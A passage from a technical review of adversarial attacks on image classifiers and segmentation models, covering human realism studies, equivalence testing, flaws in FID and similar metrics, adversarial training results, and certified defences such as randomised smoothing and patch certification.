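$R_H$ is a person's rating from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and $\Delta$ is the largest average difference that the tester will accept. The tester compares the altered images with their source photographs, so altered versions of grainy old images only have to look as real as the originals.

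Participants must first pass two tests. Because many attacks change colours, the first is a colour-blindness test, in which they must identify all five images. In the second, they must pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. They then rate 106 images one at a time: 50 photographs, 50 adversarial images and six attention checks. Three of the checks are photographs with severe and obvious damage, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two or more checks is excluded. The session takes about 18 minutes, and a study of one attack costs about £215.

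Fazlija and colleagues recommend 50 participants and $\Delta=0.2$. They based both on resampling rather than a power calculation, which would estimate the chance of detecting equivalence with a given number of people. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 from the participants in each of their first three experiments. The average rating of real photographs had a standard deviation of at most 0.036 across groups, and the most extreme groups were just under 0.2 from the overall average.

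These groups came from pools of only 61 to 74 people, so any two shared most of their members. Correcting for the overlap gives a standard deviation of about 0.06 between groups of 50 new people. That is still well below 0.2, so the sample size seems reasonable. But the 0.2 tolerance reflects how stable the ratings are, and nobody has shown that a difference of that size is too small for people to notice.

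### An equivalence test with invented numbers

SCOOTER uses two one-sided tests to check whether adversarial images look as real as photographs, to within a margin $\Delta$. If $d$ is the average rating of photographs minus that of adversarial images, the tester has to reject both $d\le-\Delta$ and $d\ge\Delta$, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for $d$ lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. An ordinary significance test can't show that the two sets look equally real, because a study that is too small can also fail to find a difference.

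The following ratings are invented. Participants give photographs an average of 0.90 and adversarial images an average of 0.81, so $d=0.09$. The difference varies between participants with a standard deviation of 0.35, which gives a standard error of $0.35/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ participants. With 50 participants that is 0.0495, and the two test statistics are

$$t_1=\frac{0.09+0.2}{0.0495}=5.86,\qquad t_2=\frac{0.09-0.2}{0.0495}=-2.22$$

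Both are beyond the critical value of 1.68 in the required direction, so the images pass. The table repeats the calculation for smaller and larger studies with the same average ratings.

| Participants | Ordinary test for a difference | 90% interval for $d$ | Equivalent within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | p = 0.44 | −0.11 to 0.29 | Not shown |
| 50 | p = 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.17 | Yes |
| 400 | p < 0.001 | 0.06 to 0.12 | Yes |

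With 10 participants, the ordinary test finds no significant difference, and a careless tester might announce that nobody can tell the images apart. With 400 it finds a highly significant difference that is too small to matter. (SCOOTER itself fits a model that also allows for differences between images, because each participant sees a different random selection.)

### Six attacks that people noticed

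Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks with 346 participants. They applied the attacks to 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the target model, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, classified correctly. In the table, success is the share of these photographs that an attack turned into adversarial examples. The last column gives the share of adversarial images that GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, rated as modified.

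| Attack | Method | Success | Rating, adversarial | Rating, photographs | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | Recolours regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2% |
| NCF | Recolours regions with colours from real scenes | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% |
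| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% |

None of the attacks came close to passing. AdvPP had the smallest gap between photographs and adversarial images, at 1.1 points, which is over five times the tolerance. None would pass even at $\Delta=1$. Fazlija and colleagues later ran a seventh study on an attack designed to transfer between models. Its rating was also −0.52, and it fooled the target on only 3.6% of the photographs.

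cAdv is the attack that workers had found hard to spot in Bhattad and colleagues' study. SCOOTER's participants had more than three seconds per image and had just seen examples of edited pictures. The target also differed. Bhattad and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, and a robust one probably requires larger changes of colour. A realism result therefore applies to an attack on a particular model, and a tester has to repeat the study after hardening the model.

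Fazlija and colleagues conclude that how often an attack fools the model isn't correlated with how realistic its images look. Six attacks are too few to settle that, and the results at the extremes look more like a trade-off between success and realism. AdvPP was the most realistic and succeeded least often, while NCF was the least realistic and succeeded most often.

Ratings also depend on the other images shown in the session. Photographs scored about 0.9 to 1.0 alongside the four more obvious attacks but only 0.59 alongside AdvPP's images, because participants became less sure which images were real. Testers should compare the rating gaps between photographs and adversarial images shown in the same session, and be careful with ratings from separate studies.

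GPT-4o worked fairly well as a first screen. Given roughly the same instructions as the participants, it rated 95.8% of the photographs as real. It flagged most of the images from four of the attacks, but only 29.5% of AdvPP's images, which people rated as far less realistic than photographs. Rating 2,966 images cost about $5, compared with about $293 for a full study with people. If a screen like this flags most of an attack's images, the tester can skip the paid study and improve the attack. Passing the screen is very weak evidence that the images look real, because the attack may have fooled the screening model as well. Newer vision-language models may do better, but a tester would first have to check them against human ratings.

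### Whether the automatic measures agree with people

Fazlija and colleagues also compared the human ratings with automatic measures. One was a Fréchet distance, calculated like FID but with features from DINOv2, a more recent network. The table orders the attacks by how realistic people found their images, from least to most. The number of adversarial images for each attack follows from its success rate.

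| Attack | Human rating | Fréchet distance | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | −1.69 | 147 | about 2,730 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 548 | about 910 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 696 | about 1,340 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 793 | about 1,270 |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 1,329 | about 420 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 1,865 | about 240 |

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) ranks the six attacks by realism in exactly the opposite order to people. Fazlija and colleagues call NCF's low FID alarming because papers commonly use FID as their main measure of realism.

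But sample size may explain much of the reversal. The calculation used every successful adversarial image, and the two attacks with the fewest images have the largest distances. AdvPP's 240 images also can't cover the same range of subjects as 2,966 photographs. The kernel distance, a related measure that can correct for sample size, ranks SemanticAdv and AdvPP first. That fits the human ratings much better, though it also ranks NCF above DiffAttack and ACA. A fair test would calculate each distance from the same number of images, made from the same photographs. Until someone does that, it is safest not to compare Fréchet distances between sets of different sizes.

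Measures that score single images did poorly too. For each attack, Fazlija and colleagues correlated people's ratings with 15 measures that compare an image with its original, including SSIM and LPIPS. A correlation of 1 would mean a measure ranked the images just as people did.

| Attack | Best of the 15 measures | Its rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | TOPIQ | 0.46 |
| DiffAttack | TOPIQ | 0.27 |
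| cAdv | PieAPP | 0.17 |
| NCF | PSNR | 0.15 |
| ACA | TOPIQ | 0.14 |
| AdvPP | TOPIQ | 0.10 |

SSIM and LPIPS can't have scored higher than these figures for any attack. On SemanticAdv's images, SSIM was the worst of the 15 measures, with a correlation of 0.07. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, was the most consistent, but its correlation on cAdv's images was slightly negative.

Noise in the ratings partly explains the weak correlations. For NCF, 61 participants gave about 3,050 ratings to 1,839 images, or fewer than two per image, so the averages are too unstable for any measure to match closely. But AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each and the correlation was still only 0.10, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

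### Errors that come before the attack

Even a perfect realism score wouldn't show that an attack caused the errors. Shen and colleagues scored their target models on photographs, on clean SPADE images and on attacked images:

| Images | DRN-105 on Cityscapes, mIoU | UPerNet on ADE20K, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.756 | 0.420 |
| Clean SPADE images | 0.620 | 0.403 |
| Song and colleagues' attack, adapted | 0.461 | – |
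| AdvSPADE | 0.010 | 0.011 |

On Cityscapes, replacing photographs with clean generated images lowers mIoU by 0.136. AdvSPADE's mIoU is 0.746 below the photograph baseline, and the switch to generated images accounts for 18% of that drop. For Song and colleagues' attack, the total drop is 0.295, and the switch accounts for 46% of it. Measuring that attack against photographs would therefore make its effect look nearly twice as large as it is.

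The gap matters even more in transfer tests. Four other Cityscapes models averaged an mIoU of 0.691 on photographs and 0.537 on clean SPADE images, a fall of 0.155. Shen and colleagues report that AdvSPADE's images lowered mIoU by about another 0.15 when transferred. So about half of the difference between photographs and transferred adversarial images is not caused by the attack. The gap also depends on the model and dataset, so a tester can't take it from another paper. One of the ADE20K models scored higher on clean SPADE images (0.362) than on photographs (0.340).

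The gap has several possible causes. The generator may have drawn something that doesn't match the label map, in which case the label is wrong. It may have drawn the right objects with unfamiliar textures, in which case the errors show a real weakness of the segmentation model. Image size may also contribute, because SPADE's street scenes are much smaller than the original photographs. Shrinking the photographs to the same size and scoring them again would measure this effect. People have to look at the regions to tell the other two causes apart.

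ACA shows why success against several models isn't enough to establish that images keep their labels. Its images lowered an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 99% to 27%, and 53% of them fooled all four of the extra models that Fazlija and colleagues tried. The researchers take this as a sign that the attack is strong, but they also describe ACA's outputs as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals and often show the main object in an abstract way. Some of those objects may no longer be recognisable. Participants rated how real the images looked but weren't asked what they showed, so we can't tell from the study how many of the models' answers were wrong.

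### A checking protocol for segmentation

1. Prepare three sets of images from the same label maps, all at the same size: photographs, clean counterparts (from a second generator in AdvSPADE's case) and adversarial images.
2. Score the model on all three sets. Count an error as the attack's work only if the model was right about that region or object in the clean counterpart.
3. Have people label regions. Show an image with one region outlined and ask what is inside, with the full list of classes and a "can't tell" option, but don't show the label map or the model's answer. Include every object that the attack supposedly hid, a random sample of other regions, and some regions from photographs to show how often raters make mistakes. Also ask them to mark objects that the map doesn't contain. If raters find no mismatch in 300 random regions, the true rate is probably below 1%.
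4. Test realism with an equivalence test. Mix all three sets in one session, fix $\Delta$ in advance, and report two gaps. The gap between clean and adversarial images measures what the attack cost in realism, and the gap between photographs and adversarial images shows whether the result looks real. FID, SSIM and LPIPS can help to choose between settings along the way, as long as the sets are the same size.

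To see how much steps 2 and 3 can change a result, suppose the label maps contain 1,000 pedestrians and the model misses 630 of them in the adversarial images.

| Count | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All missed pedestrians | 630 / 1,000 | 63% |
| Only those the model found in the clean counterparts (800, of which it now misses 450) | 450 / 800 | 56% |
| Only those that raters can still see in the adversarial images (700, of which it misses 360) | 360 / 700 | 51% |

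Raters couldn't recognise 90 of the 450 newly missed pedestrians. Those 90 misses aren't adversarial errors, because people couldn't see the pedestrians either.

Scans need expert raters, because a crowd worker can't judge whether an ultrasound image looks normal or where a nodule ends. Each expert should see a mixture of real, clean and adversarial scans without knowing which is which, and draw the outline by hand before seeing any prediction. Experts disagree about unaltered scans too, so the tester should check whether their outlines differ more from the label map on adversarial scans than on clean ones, and whether the measured size changes in a consistent direction. If it does, the attack has moved the lesion's visible edge, and the label map is no longer correct. A handful of radiologists is rarely enough to prove equivalence within a narrow tolerance, as the example with 10 participants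 showed, so the tester should report the confidence interval and avoid claiming that experts can't see the difference.

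## Retraining and certifying a model

Once a tester has found images that a segmentation model gets wrong, the model can be trained on them. This is called adversarial training, and it makes models much harder to attack with small perturbations. The alternative is a certificate, a proof that no change of a certain kind can alter a prediction. Neither method has been shown to protect a segmentation model against generated scenes in general.

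Before retraining a model on images from successful attacks, the tester should remove any that no longer match their label maps. For example, if an attack has faded a pedestrian until nobody can see them, training on the original label map teaches the model to find pedestrians where none are visible. The tester should also keep some scenes out of training, so that the final test uses streets or patients the model hasn't seen.

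### Training against an attack

For norm-bounded attacks, adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attacked images relative to the clean ones. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so a few steps of an attack stand in for it. The attack has to run again for every batch, because the weights keep changing and old perturbations stop working. With $k$ attack steps, training costs about $k+1$ times as much as usual. One-step attacks would be cheapest, but according to Gu and colleagues they don't fool segmentation models well enough to be useful in training.

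Gu and colleagues attack half of each batch with SegPGD and leave the other half clean. The table shows mIoU (%) for their PSPNets, first on clean images and then under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Attack used in training | PASCAL VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 / 3.4 | 74.0 / 0.3 |
| PGD, 3 steps | 74.5 / 13.9 | 71.3 / 4.0 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 75.4 / 14.5 | 71.0 / 13.0 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 75.0 / 17.0 | 69.9 / 22.8 |
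| SegPGD, 7 steps | 74.5 / 19.2 | 70.2 / 23.1 |

Clean accuracy falls by only 1 to 4 points. On Cityscapes, SegPGD has a large advantage over PGD when training uses three steps, but an advantage of only 0.3 points with seven. The number of steps matters more than the choice between the two attacks. Even the best of these models loses about two thirds of its mIoU under attack, and a stronger test such as SEA would probably lower the scores further.

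### Starting from a robust backbone

Croce and colleagues start with a backbone from an ImageNet classifier that has already had adversarial training, rather than from an ordinary one. They call the method PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training). The rest of the network starts from random weights as usual, and training uses plain PGD with cross-entropy at 4/255.

They tested the resulting models with SEA. The table gives mIoU (%) for a UPerNet on PASCAL VOC, and the cost column compares each recipe with 50 epochs of ordinary training.

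| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3× | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3× | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18× | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6× | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6× | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36× | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs, whether the model gains any robustness depends on the backbone. With five steps, a model with the robust backbone becomes as robust in 50 epochs as one with an ordinary backbone does in 300. These epoch counts exclude training the robust classifier, which is reasonable because such classifiers are free to download.

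Croce and colleagues say that the gains in robustness don't reduce clean performance much. That holds on PASCAL VOC, where the ordinary model scored 77.2%. On ADE20K, however, the best robust UPerNet scored 31.7%, which is 13% lower than the 36.4% scored by a model that gained no robustness from two-step training. An attack at 4/255 lowered the robust model's score to 17.2%.

They also report that PIR-AT beats SegPGD training by at least 17.6 points at 8/255, but this compares a UPerNet with a PSPNet. Their PSPNet trained with PIR-AT scored 68.9% on clean images and 11.2% at 8/255. Gu and colleagues' PSPNet scored 17.0% at 8/255, but in a weaker test and after training at the larger budget, so it isn't clear which recipe is better on the same architecture.

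Pixel accuracy can make these models look more robust than they are. The UPerNet still labels 71.7% of pixels correctly at 8/255, but a model that labelled everything as background would get about 74%. The UPerNet's mIoU of 34.6% is better evidence that it still recognises objects.

### EroSeg-AT

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* keeps the usual training scheme but generates the adversarial examples with EroSeg, on the theory that a stronger attack exposes more of the model's weaknesses. The paper compares five attacks as training methods. The table shows its seven-step results for DeepLabV3, with clean mIoU first, then mIoU under 20-step PGD. The last column averages the attacked scores over DeepLabV3 and PSPNet, both datasets and three attacks (10-step PGD, 20-step PGD and CW, an older optimisation-based attack).

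| Attack used in training | PASCAL VOC | Cityscapes | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 / 5.5 | 60.1 / 1.5 | 8.1 |
| PGD | 65.8 / 25.1 | 46.7 / 21.9 | 31.5 |
| SegPGD | 67.9 / 24.6 | 45.0 / 20.0 | 30.1 |
| CosPGD | 66.1 / 25.1 | 46.3 / 23.4 | 31.7 |
| RP-PGD | 69.3 / 26.0 | 50.5 / 24.6 | 32.7 |
| EroSeg | 71.5 / 26.6 | 50.9 / 25.4 | 34.0 |

EroSeg-AT has the best scores in every column, but its lead is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper compares EroSeg-AT's average of 34.0% with 31.5% for existing methods, which is the mean of the four rivals. The best rival, RP-PGD, is about 1.3 points behind. The clearer benefit is in clean accuracy on PASCAL VOC, where EroSeg-AT keeps nearly 6 points more than PGD training does.

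In Croce and colleagues' experiments, SegPGD training did worse than PGD training, the opposite of what Gu and colleagues found. Croce and colleagues also tried their own attack losses in training and saw no improvement over cross-entropy. So a better attack doesn't reliably make a better training method.

The tests also stop at 20 steps of PGD. On Cityscapes, the mIoU of Gu and colleagues' model trained with three-step PGD fell from 17.3% after 20 steps to 4.0% after 100. Until someone runs SEA on the EroSeg-AT models, their scores are best read as upper limits on their robustness.

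### From small perturbations to generated scenes

Adversarial training with PGD teaches a model to make stable predictions on images within $\epsilon$ of real photographs. A generated street scene is much further than $\epsilon$ from those photographs, so there is no particular reason to expect the same stability on it.

Shen and colleagues tested this with AdvSPADE. They trained both of their target models on PGD examples with 10 steps at 8/255, then attacked the retrained models. These are the mIoU scores:

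| Attack on the PGD-trained model | DRN-D-105, Cityscapes | UPerNet, ADE20K |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on photographs | 0.325 | 0.239 |
| PGD on ordinary SPADE images | 0.225 | 0.197 |
| AdvSPADE | 0.033 | 0.024 |

Before retraining, PGD had lowered DRN-D-105's score to 0.036 on photographs, and AdvSPADE had lowered it to 0.010. Retraining therefore helped a lot against PGD but hardly at all against AdvSPADE. The last two rows give the fairest comparison because both use generated scenes, and the gap between them is still large.

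The PGD scores come from the same 10-step attack that the models saw in training, so they probably overstate the models' robustness, though it is hard to know by how much. Under a 100-step attack, Gu and colleagues' Cityscapes model trained with three steps collapsed, but the one trained with seven kept 22.8%. Shen and colleagues trained with 10 steps, so their models may behave more like the seven-step one. If so, the result is good evidence that robustness to small perturbations doesn't protect a model against generated scenes. But Shen and colleagues don't give the retrained models' scores on clean SPADE images, so some of AdvSPADE's effect could come from the generator.

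Experiments on classifiers point the same way. Poursaeed and colleagues trained scene classifiers on different attacks and tested each against all of them. The numbers are accuracy (%):

| Trained on | Clean | StyleGAN attack | PGD | Warping | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN examples | 89.5 | 78.4 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 52.3 |
| PGD | 81.2 | 6.3 | 56.7 | 5.1 | 37.9 |
| Warping | 76.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 66.0 | 4.1 |
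| Recolouring | 88.6 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 60.7 |

Each classifier best resists the attack it was trained on. Training on generated examples carries over to other attacks much better than the other three methods do, perhaps because those examples vary more. But these results are for a task with one label per image, and nobody has published a comparable table for segmentation.

### What a 1.8% success rate shows

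Shen and colleagues also tried the reverse, training DRN-D-105 for 50 epochs on AdvSPADE's images and then attacking it with PGD, which succeeded on 1.8% of images. They conclude that this training made the model more robust to an attack it wasn't trained on.

The figure can't support that conclusion, because it uses the 95% wrong-pixel criterion. Earlier results for this model showed that an attack can have a success rate of 0% and still remove most of the model's mIoU. Suppose the retrained model labelled only the road correctly under attack, and the road covered a third of every image. No attack could make 95% of the pixels wrong, so the success rate would be 0%. But every other class would have an IoU of 0, so mIoU could be at most 1/19, or about 0.05.

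Shen and colleagues give neither the PGD budget nor the mIoU for this test. If the budget was 8/255, retraining cut the success rate from 22.2% to 1.8%, which could mean a real improvement or a few more correct pixels in each image. If it was 1/255, PGD succeeded slightly more often against the retrained model (1.8%) than against the undefended one (0%). They also don't report training a new AdvSPADE generator against the retrained model, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining fixed the weakness that AdvSPADE had exploited.

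### Can retraining improve clean accuracy?

Training on norm-bounded examples usually costs some clean accuracy. Poursaeed and colleagues claim that training on their generated examples raises it, because these examples stay close to realistic images. For segmentation they used the attack on SPADE's scale and shift values, with the first 10 images generated from each starting image. These are the pixel accuracies on COCO-Stuff:

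| DeepLab-v2 | Clean | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.9% | 2.7% |
| Retrained | 69.1% | 60.2% |

The recovery under attack is large, but it shows resistance only to the attack used in training. The 1.2-point gain on clean images is less certain. The retrained model scores 69.3% in Poursaeed and colleagues' earlier version of the paper and 69.1% in the later one, with no explanation for the change. Neither version reports the spread over repeated training runs. Both also omit the mIoU, which would show whether small classes improved too.

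The "clean" images were probably SPADE images too, and a model trained on SPADE images may simply get better at segmenting them. To test whether the adversarial changes matter, a tester can train a second model on the same number of clean counterparts and compare both models on photographs. If they improve equally, the gain came from the extra data.

The claim also does not hold for every kind of generated example. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on examples from Song and colleagues' method, clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points on handwritten digits, 1.4 on house numbers and 1.1 on faces. They blame the quality of those images, which seems plausible.

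### Certifying each pixel with noise

A test can show only that the attacks tried so far have failed, while a certificate also covers attacks not yet invented, as long as they stay within its limits.

The most widely used method is randomised smoothing, which started with classifiers. It adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies every copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least $\tau$ under the noise, with $\tau$ above one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

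$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

can change it. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev extended this to segmentation in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021). Their method segments the noisy copies and takes a separate vote at each pixel. Some pixels, such as those on the edge of an object, change class from copy to copy. The method abstains on pixels whose vote doesn't clearly pass $\tau$, because if it had to certify every pixel, one unstable pixel would make certification fail for the whole image.

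The method also has to allow for the number of votes. A full Cityscapes photograph has about two million pixels, and if each had a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, there could be 2,000 false certificates. The method therefore makes the test stricter to keep the chance of even one false certificate in the image below a chosen level. For example, with 100 noisy copies, $\tau=0.75$, an overall error level of 0.1% and the simplest correction, at least 98 copies have to agree on a pixel's class.

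The guarantee holds simultaneously for all the pixels that received a label. The number of these pixels depends on the model, the image and the noise. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the model less accurate and more likely to abstain. Pedestrians cover so few pixels that a method could certify 99% of an image and abstain on every person in it, so testers should report the certified share for each class. A certified label may still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the label won't change.

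The radius is small for large images. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$, it is 0.17. Changing every colour value in a Cityscapes photograph by a single step of 1/255 gives a Euclidean distance of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2048\times1024\times3}}{255}\approx 9.8,$$

which is 58 times the certified radius. A certificate of this size therefore doesn't rule out the norm-bounded attacks that segmentation papers commonly use.

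### Certifying against patches

*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that relies on a patch leaving the rest of the image unchanged. The method masks part of the image, fills the gap with an inpainting model and segments the result. It repeats this with different masks and compares the label maps. It works with any segmentation model without retraining.

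The method has two versions:

- For detection, the masks are arranged so that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. The segmentation from that mask is the same as it would be without the patch. A pixel qualifies for a certificate if all masks agree with the normal output on the clean image. If a patch then changes that pixel's label, at least one mask will disagree and raise an alarm.
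- For recovery, each masked image shows only part of the scene, so a patch can affect only a few of them. Suppose it can reach at most two out of five. If all five agree on a pixel before the attack, at least three still agree afterwards, and the majority label stays the same.

On ADE20K, Yatsura and colleagues certified an average of 64% of pixel predictions for detecting a patch that covers 1% of the image, and 48% for recovering from a patch that covers 0.5%. Recovery is harder because the system has to produce the right label instead of just flagging an attack.

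These patches are smaller than most in the driving tests. Nesti and colleagues' digital patch covered 3.8% of the image, and a nearby billboard can cover much more. The certificate also depends on the assumed number of patches, so a guarantee for one patch doesn't apply to an attack that uses two billboards.

### Why generated scenes fall outside both guarantees

Both certificates start from a given image. Smoothing covers every image within a small distance of it, and the patch method covers every image that differs from it only in one small region. A scene generated by AdvSPADE has no original image, and it differs from any photograph of a similar street in nearly every pixel.

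A tester can still run either method on the generated scene itself. But if the model confidently labels the road as a building, the method may certify that wrong label. The certificate would be valid because it guarantees only that small changes to the scene won't change the label.

Poursaeed and colleagues tested a classifier with randomised smoothing on generated images of cars and cats. Its accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on images with altered fine detail and 21.7% on images with altered style. No certificate turned out to be false, so their description of this as breaking the certified defence isn't quite right. The same was true of the certified digit classifier that Song and colleagues attacked. Poursaeed and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how to define a provable defence against unrestricted attacks. Such a proof would need a mathematical description of all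 the images that look real to people, which nobody has.

### Attacking the defended model

An attack built against the old model is a poor test of the new one. The tester has to assume that the attacker knows about the defence and build a new attack against it, which is called adaptive testing. The ultrasound defences described earlier show why this matters, because the researchers created the attacks before adding the defences.

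Croce and colleagues make a similar criticism of two defences that clean up a street photograph before segmenting it, one with an autoencoder and one with a Wiener filter. Their inventors tested them only with limited attacks, and stronger tests have already defeated similar defences for classifiers. What a tester should change depends on the defence:

| Defence | Adapted attack |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training with small perturbations | Run SEA on the new weights, then try a generated attack |
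| Training on generated scenes | Train a new generator against the retrained model, then try a different type of generator |
| Filtering or denoising the image | Include the filter when computing gradients, or replace it with a smooth approximation for that step |
| Random changes to the image | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A detector for attacked images | Penalise the attack for triggering the detector |
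| A certificate | Check its assumptions, then attack with changes it doesn't cover |

Croce and colleagues say that hidden gradients, which can mislead SEA, are typically not a problem for adversarially trained models. For the other defences, a tester should add an attack that uses only queries or transfer.

For generated scenes, one round of retraining isn't enough to show that the repair worked. The tester should train a new generator against the repaired model for as long as the first, and have people check its images again. If the new generator does as much damage as the old one, the model has learned to recognise one generator's output and still has the underlying weakness. If it does less, the tester can add its images to the training set and repeat the cycle until the damage stops falling. The tester should compare IoU for each class on photographs, clean counterparts and the newest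 adversarial images, all from scenes kept out of training.
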